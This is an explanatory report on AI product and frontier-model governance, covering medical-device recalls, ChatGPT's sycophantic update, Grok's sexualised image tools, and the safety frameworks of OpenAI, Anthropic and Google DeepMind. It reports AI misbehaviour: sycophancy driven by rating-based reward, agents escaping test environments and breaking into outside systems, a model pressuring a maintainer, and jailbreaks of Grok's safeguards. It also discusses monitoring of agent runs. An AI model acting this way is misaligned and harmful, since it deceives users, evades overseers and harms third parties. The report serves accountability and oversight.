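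Whether a device included hardware was a better predictor of recall. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner can overheat or break whether or not its AI was validated. If makers of such equipment also publish fewer clinical studies, hardware would explain part of the link Lee and colleagues found, since they did not adjust for it.

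But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model included safety problems reported after a device went on sale. Suppose poor validation lets a fault through, users report it, and the manufacturer recalls the device. Holding the reports constant then hides part of the harm done by poor validation. Their method also pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid false findings among more than 30 variables. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates. The studies draw on largely the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

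The type of company complicates the comparison further. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice faults, and they may have larger departments for handling recalls. Neither study measured how much hospitals used each device.

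A recall therefore shows that a device had a fault and that someone found it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their faults are harder to see.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The proposal seems worthwhile even if validation prevents fewer recalls than they estimate, because it would produce evidence about devices that have not been recalled.

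### Faults that produce no report

**Post-market monitoring** is the systematic collection and review of data on how a product performs after it is sold or put into use. European law requires it for many AI systems. In the US, monitoring of medical devices depends heavily on reports of individual events. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

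Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for nearly two-thirds of the reports. Their makers may just be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often anyone used a device without trouble, so the counts don't show that these two devices are the worst.

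The reports also lack much of the information an investigator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for medical devices overall. Only two reports concerned deaths, and in both the text indicated that the device was not at fault. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury but traced the error to a human analyst.

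Better forms would fix some of this, but each report would still describe a single patient, and some faults appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault is visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

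A gradual loss of accuracy is equally hard to see from the ward. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and its alert catches 60% of them. If the mix of patients changes and the alert then catches only 45%, it misses 150 more patients a year, about three a week, spread over many wards and shifts. Each case looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. The software has not crashed, and nurses can't report a missing alert if they don't know it should have appeared. When Michigan's nurses complained in 2020, it was about too many alerts, which staff notice at once.

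Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, which also produces no report. They suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates on changes in their training data and in the conditions where hospitals use the device, and that they check whether similar patients get similar results. Hospitals would still have to supply patient outcomes, because a vendor can't tell from its scores alone which patients had sepsis.

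Once an alert is live, comparing its scores with outcomes can overstate its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help define a suspected infection, so the alert can help create the cases that appear to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the new version went live. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by testing while clinicians could not see the scores, which is easy only before a hospital starts relying on the alert.

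## ChatGPT's flattering update and Grok's image tools: faults exposed after release

Faults in consumer AI products tend to surface soon after release because anyone can see what a chatbot writes or draws and show it to others. A nurse, by contrast, cannot see an alert that never appeared. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. xAI took two to three weeks to restrict the tool, and reporters soon found gaps in the restrictions.

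### How ChatGPT's update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the launch, explains how the company trained and checked the update. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good engineering report on a service outage.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. It scores the model's answers to a prompt with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and to users' liking, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had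 been limiting **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice.

The company had run several kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
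| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the replies seem helpful, respectful and in keeping with company principles | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | How a small group of users reacted to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI explicitly discourages it in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. This failure differed from the one at Meta, where reviewers had approved a bad rule for chatbots.

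A less obvious weakness of the A/B test was that OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that had helped distort the model in training. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery. Epic's developers had made a similar mistake when they tested their sepsis alert against a definition of sepsis that depended on what clinicians had already done.

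Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest error was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had actually talked to the model. The testers had the expertise for what bank regulators call effective challenge, but lacked the standing it requires.

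The decision probably looked more reasonable at the time. A company that stopped every launch because a tester felt uneasy would release very little, and these testers had not said exactly what was wrong. But OpenAI could have responded to their unease by running one more test. For example, staff could have given the old and new versions the same 200 messages, each describing a plainly bad plan. If the old version had endorsed 20 of the plans and the new one 60, the difference would have been very unlikely to be due to chance, and the testers would have had quantitative evidence to weigh against the A/B results.

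### Five days from rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

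Users had meanwhile found alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reports that one praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick and another congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI estimate cited in the brief, so even a fault that lasted five days could reach many of them.

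OpenAI could roll back quickly because it still had the old version and ran ChatGPT itself, so no customer had to install anything. Epic had much less control over its sepsis alert, because each hospital decided when to replace it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has even less control, because it cannot recall the copies.

As at JPMorgan, even a fast rollback does not undo what people did while the faulty version was running. A user who stopped taking medication on Saturday with ChatGPT's encouragement gets little help from a better model on Tuesday, unless someone explains that the encouragement came from a faulty version. OpenAI explained the fault publicly, but Georgetown Law asked how the company had informed the people who received such replies.

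The earlier version also showed some sycophancy. Georgetown Law's brief describes it as an industry-wide problem that existed before the April update and continued after the rollback. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted in the brief, said that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The brief also describes people whose delusions grew worse during conversations with ChatGPT, including a man who died after charging at police with a knife. It does not link these cases to the five days in April, and the rollback did not necessarily remove the danger.

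### Promises that are hard to check

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this even when the evidence was only an indirect measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and broaden its other tests;
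- give testers' impressions more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch and comment directly;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had done what it promised. The brief gave some reason for doubt, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that April. But three months is a short time to judge new procedures.

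Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as publishing release notes. The promise to block launches is much harder to check because blocked launches rarely become public. OpenAI could provide better evidence by reporting how many updates it had delayed over behaviour problems and who decided to delay them. Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the April update.

### Grok's image tools

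Grok works inside X, Musk's social network, and through its own app and website. In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). In December, the company opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

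Apps that digitally undress people had existed for years, but mostly on obscure websites and Telegram channels, and they usually required some effort or payment. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reports that X users only had to upload a woman's photograph and type "hey @grok put her in a bikini".

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts over just a few days, or 41% of those it reviewed, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the figure at just over three million, or 65%, but it also counted images of men and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure for child sexual abuse material, which is at least 23,000 images.

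Users traded "jailbreak" prompts to get around Grok's safeguards, which seem to have been weak. Virginia alleges that the system prompt contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

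X also had a formal risk process that should have covered Grok. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the law mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A bank's model inventory is meant to prevent omissions like that of Grok.

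Three experts told Reuters that X had ignored warnings from civil society and child safety groups, including a 2025 letter that predicted "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". One of the people who gave the warning said it was made in August, about four months before the editing tool reached all users.

### Restrictions in stages

By 3 January 2026, the international press was reporting users' complaints. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". The account publishes the chatbot's own replies, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote or approved this one. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the same day, Malaysia's communications regulator said it was investigating and the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton called for X to disable its AI functions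 until the authorities had looked into them.

*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth. On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This left fewer people able to use the tool but did not stop subscribers from abusing it. Virginia's lawyers later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

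Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company went further on 14 January. It said it had stopped all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

But the announcement concerned the Grok account on X, and people could also use the chatbot privately. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures and warned it that the people shown did not consent. dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent* reports that they used photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and that Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 17 cases, it did so after they had said they would use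 the picture to humiliate the person in it.

A second round of tests produced a lower rate, though Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was chance. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They also tried the prompts they had used on Grok, or nearly the same ones, on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None produced an image, so xAI's competitors already had safeguards that worked against these prompts.

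The problem appears to have continued for months. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were also openly sharing guides to evading the restrictions.

### Investigations and lawsuits

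The fastest official response came from Malaysia and Indonesia, which temporarily banned Grok in January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, partly to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as British law requires (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

Nine months later, Ofcom had still made no finding. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Ofcom had also discovered that users who had not proved they were adults could see some age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission's investigation of X was also unresolved when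 Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

Dupré reports that three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over sexual images, some of which abusers made from one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order to stop further ones. Both states' claims rely heavily on news reports, and the courts have not yet ruled on them. X responded with a statement about protecting children.

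In July 2026, xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in other cases were arguing that xAI itself was responsible. Both arguments may be partly right. A person who makes such an image can be guilty of a crime, and the company that supplied the tool can still be at fault for leaving out safeguards its competitors had. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, evidently expects some liability. Its stock market listing documents put the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

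### The EU ban on nudification tools

The scandal also led EU lawmakers and member states to agree in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. The agreement followed what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The ban, which has applied since 2 December, covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material.

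The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars a company from releasing a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also bars the release of a general image tool without adequate safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it. The safeguards must reliably prevent the abuse and correct any misuse that the company observes or hears about, so promising to act on complaints is not enough. The EU judges prevention partly against the state of the art, so a company in xAI's position would struggle to argue that refusal was technically impossible when three competing chatbots had refused the same requests.

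But the EU's ban excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Many pictures of women in bikinis, the kind that made Grok notorious in January, will therefore fall outside it, although they may still break other laws. The EU presumably wanted to protect harmless uses such as virtual clothes fitting, which the regulation mentions.

Violations of the EU ban on AI nudification apps can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content "after the harm is done" was "not nearly enough". The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Enforcement will take time. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on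 AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online the day the ban began to apply.

### The two cases side by side

| | ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Grok's image tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reviewed it, and when?** | OpenAI's staff and a small group of users, before launch, without a test for sycophancy | Any review before launch is unclear; X's EU risk reports omitted Grok |
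| **Who found the fault, and how long after it began?** | Users and OpenAI's own staff, about three days after the rollout began | Users, within days of the December release; outside groups had predicted it in August |
| **Who could stop it?** | OpenAI | xAI and X; governments could block access in their own countries |
| **Who answered for it?** | OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company but named nobody | Still in dispute among xAI, its users, two US states and regulators |
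| **How did the firm recover, and what did it change?** | New instructions in about three days, full rollback in about five; promised to block launches over behaviour problems | A limit to paying users by 9 January and a wider restriction on 14 January, both incomplete |

People outside the firms were important in detecting both problems, and a study of 480 AI incidents examines how common this is. But detection explains little of the difference in recovery, because xAI also knew about its problem within days. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, while xAI kept its tool running and restricted parts of it. xAI could presumably have switched off image editing for everyone on 9 January, since it did so for users who did not pay.

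### When a firm can reasonably learn from use

OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. A team that tests 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of missing it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each in a week, the fault appears about 50,000 times, and no company can test 500 million conversations before release.

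People also change how they use a product. OpenAI said that a year earlier it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A test based on the previous year's conversations might have included few with people in distress, for whom flattery is most dangerous.

These are good reasons to keep monitoring after release, but neither fault was rare or hard to foresee. Some of OpenAI's own testers sensed a problem before launch, and the Model Spec already described the behaviour to look for. Grok's fault would have been very easy to test for. If each attempt succeeded as often as the Reuters reporters' requests did, a tester who tried twice would have had about a 97% chance of getting a sexualised picture. xAI's staff could have run the test without harming anyone by using photographs of themselves, as the reporters did.

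Finding faults after release is easiest to defend when the harm is reversible, the firm hears about it quickly and a rollback works. An update that made ChatGPT's replies too long would meet all these conditions. The April update met them for most users, who found the flattery silly or annoying and soon had the old version back, but not for anyone who acted on dangerous encouragement over the weekend.

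Grok's image tools almost completely fail the reversibility condition. The harm occurs when the picture appears, and deleting it does not remove the copies other people have saved. The person in the picture may never have used Grok, so she has not accepted any risk and cannot avoid it by closing an account. A faster rollback would have reduced the number of victims but would not have helped those whose pictures were already public.

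User ratings and growth can also mislead a firm. ChatGPT's users rated the update well, and X's user numbers grew while people were using Grok to humiliate women. A company that judges a release mainly by these measures will be slow to notice this kind of harm, especially when the victims are not its users. It needs a complaints channel open to anyone, and staff who can switch off a feature without first showing that it is unpopular.

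Releasing a product in stages can limit the damage. If OpenAI had kept the April update to 5% of its users over the weekend, it might have exposed about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. Its planned trials with volunteers could also collect more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up button, although people who volunteer to test software may be less vulnerable than those who ask a chatbot whether to stop taking their medication. For a tool like Grok's, a smaller release is a poor substitute for testing with people who have agreed to it. The New York Times conservatively estimated that Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and even 1% of that would have been about 18,000.

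## Frontier developers: who can stop a model before release

OpenAI's flattering update went through the company's ordinary launch checks. For much larger dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI and other leading developers have separate policies called **frontier safety frameworks**. Each one sets out which catastrophic risks the company looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Twelve companies have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul.

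The frameworks cover only a small part of what a bank's risk department would worry about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. Encouraging someone to stop taking medication falls outside all three categories, so the company's most formal review would not have checked a chatbot for it.

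### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and planned safeguards for each model in scope. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the leaders can act without its advice.

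The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review management's decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, and oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. Few bank directors have such a clear duty to put safety first. But OpenAI's directors can only reverse a decision they know about, and the advisers who know most about a model depend on management for their seats.

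Anthropic gives its board a smaller role in individual decisions. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors to the board.

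The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report when the decision to release relies in major part on the argument that a competitor's model already poses the same risk. For example, Anthropic might find that its model could help a terrorist, but argue that releasing it would add little danger because a competitor's model already offers the same help. The exception makes sense because every developer can use this argument about every other. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people who want to go ahead, also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the board gets a vote.

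Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

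Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but a fixed rule gave a worried employee something to cite when arguing with the chief executive. Without that rule, more depends on who makes the decision.

Google DeepMind has published much less about who can stop a release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the company's framework as version 3.0 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, this version refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and does not name them. The company also loosened its commitment on what happens after release. In the previous version, it wrote that it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing, and it now writes that it "may" do so if monitoring shows a need.

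| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the model?** | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff | Not named in the framework |
| **Who decides?** | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named in the framework |
| **Who can overrule them?** | The board | The board and the Trust, whose approval is needed only when comparisons with competitors play a major role | Not named in the framework |

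Anthropic's board could presumably intervene in other cases too, since boards can replace chief executives. But that is a drastic way to stop one release, and the policy doesn't provide a milder one.

### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was written by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored each company's framework on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

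Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The governance scores show how much the three companies' arrangements differ.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
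| Group that challenges management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| **Governance as a whole** | 35% | 49% | 12% | 49% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have almost opposite strengths. A company that copied the best governance practice on every criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Copying the best practices for testing and measuring risk would yield only 39%. This is probably because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well, whereas banks have had risk committees and auditors for decades. Developers could adopt such committees and auditors without any scientific advance.

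The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. SaferAI points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the customary safety document, although the company promised in its framework to share test results. Google DeepMind may have firm internal rules that it has chosen not to publish. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

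The table is partly out of date. Its score for Anthropic is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, and there is no clear sign that SaferAI has rescored the company since the February rewrite. Under the current version, staff can report breaches to more than one person, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic still commissions a yearly outside review, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

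### The case for internal auditors

None of the three companies scores well on internal audit. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that this is the obvious gap to close. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how dangerous a model is.

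An auditor might find that the company skipped a test that other developers run, or that the people who built a model also interpreted its results. Auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promises to pause. Pausing is extremely costly, so everyone involved has reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and some may comply only on paper. Schuett adds that auditors could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, since they do not answer to management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

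In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned, and several directors left after criticism from staff and the public. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome.

Schuett acknowledges most of the proposal's limits. Audits add friction and may delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer.

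The shortage of experts is probably less serious than it looks. An auditor needs deep technical knowledge to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is sound, but not to check whether staff ran it before the chief executive decided on release. At JPMorgan, someone with no knowledge of derivatives could have discovered that nobody had automated the spreadsheet. A more serious problem is that auditors can only inform the board, which does little good if the board is unwilling to stop a model.

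### Risk before release

Release is also too late to begin a review, because developers first use a new model themselves to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The model may work on a company's systems for months before the company decides whether to release it. Anthropic's policy considers the possibility that such a model could sabotage the training of later models or distort the evidence about its own safety. Waiting until release to review it would be like a bank using a model to make loans before validating it.

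In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems, according to a December Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies. The incidents did not result from customers using a released product, so a review that began only at release would have come too late.

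Testing by outsiders carries similar risks. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with some safeguards disabled. The model acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

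One of OpenAI's incidents involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Meta's questionnaire for product teams has the same weakness, because it also depends on someone correctly predicting where problems will occur.

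OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Automated detectors check for signs such as unauthorised access and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. An agent could do a lot of damage in that hour, but people on call can stop the run without waiting for a committee or the chief executive.

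### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a tracked area, and during development for one with "Critical" capability, whatever the company's release plans. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

The first model to reach that level was called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)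 confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model with stronger protections two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

This is good evidence that a review before release can stop work at a frontier developer, at least for a while. The company announced the problem promptly and accepted costly delays. But neither August announcement identifies who ordered the pauses, so it is hard to tell whether the Safety Advisory Group prevailed over anyone or management wanted to pause anyway.

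The episode also exposed a gap in the framework, which in 2025 did not yet specify which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update. OpenAI was therefore working out the standard while it prepared to release the model that had to meet it. It released the model 27 days after the first warning. A bank's validators would worry if the bank set its threshold for acceptable errors after seeing a model's results, even if the threshold turned out to be reasonable.

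### A 14-day wait

Anthropic's policy deals with internal use mainly through reporting. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. If staff had already worked with the model for three weeks by then, the analysis could appear more than seven weeks after they started.

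On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced an experiment that comes closer to a review before use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, or work to make AI more powerful. This internal use probably has the most lasting consequences, because a flaw in one model could affect the next.

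A fixed wait is easy to understand, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check whether staff had followed it. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on what staff do in those two weeks and who can extend them. If a tester finds something worrying on day 13 and nobody has the authority to add another week, the wait is only a delay. The wait also appears to leave staff free to use a new model for other kinds of work from the first day.

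Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate supports Anthropic's view that one company's pause achieves little when its competitors carry on, although the six weeks may still make Anthropic's own model safer. The delay also confirms that a chief executive can choose to stop a model, so the frameworks matter most when he doesn't want to.

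### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

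OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored had included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference, so the new agreements are a real advance. They also help where reviewers would otherwise see only what the business shows them, as at JPMorgan, because an assessor with an employee's access can look for evidence that management did not think to provide.

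Unlike METR's staff, though, bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can publish a warning about a model but cannot stop its release. Even legal powers do not guarantee results, as the OCC's inaction over JPMorgan showed.

The right to redact can also let a company withhold an assessor's main findings. Suppose an assessor concludes that a safeguard fails in one attempt out of 50. The company might reasonably remove the description of the method, which could help attackers. If it also removed the failure rate, readers would lose the finding. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its Risk Reports are to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Embedded assessors could do the same.

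### The dismissals at OpenAI

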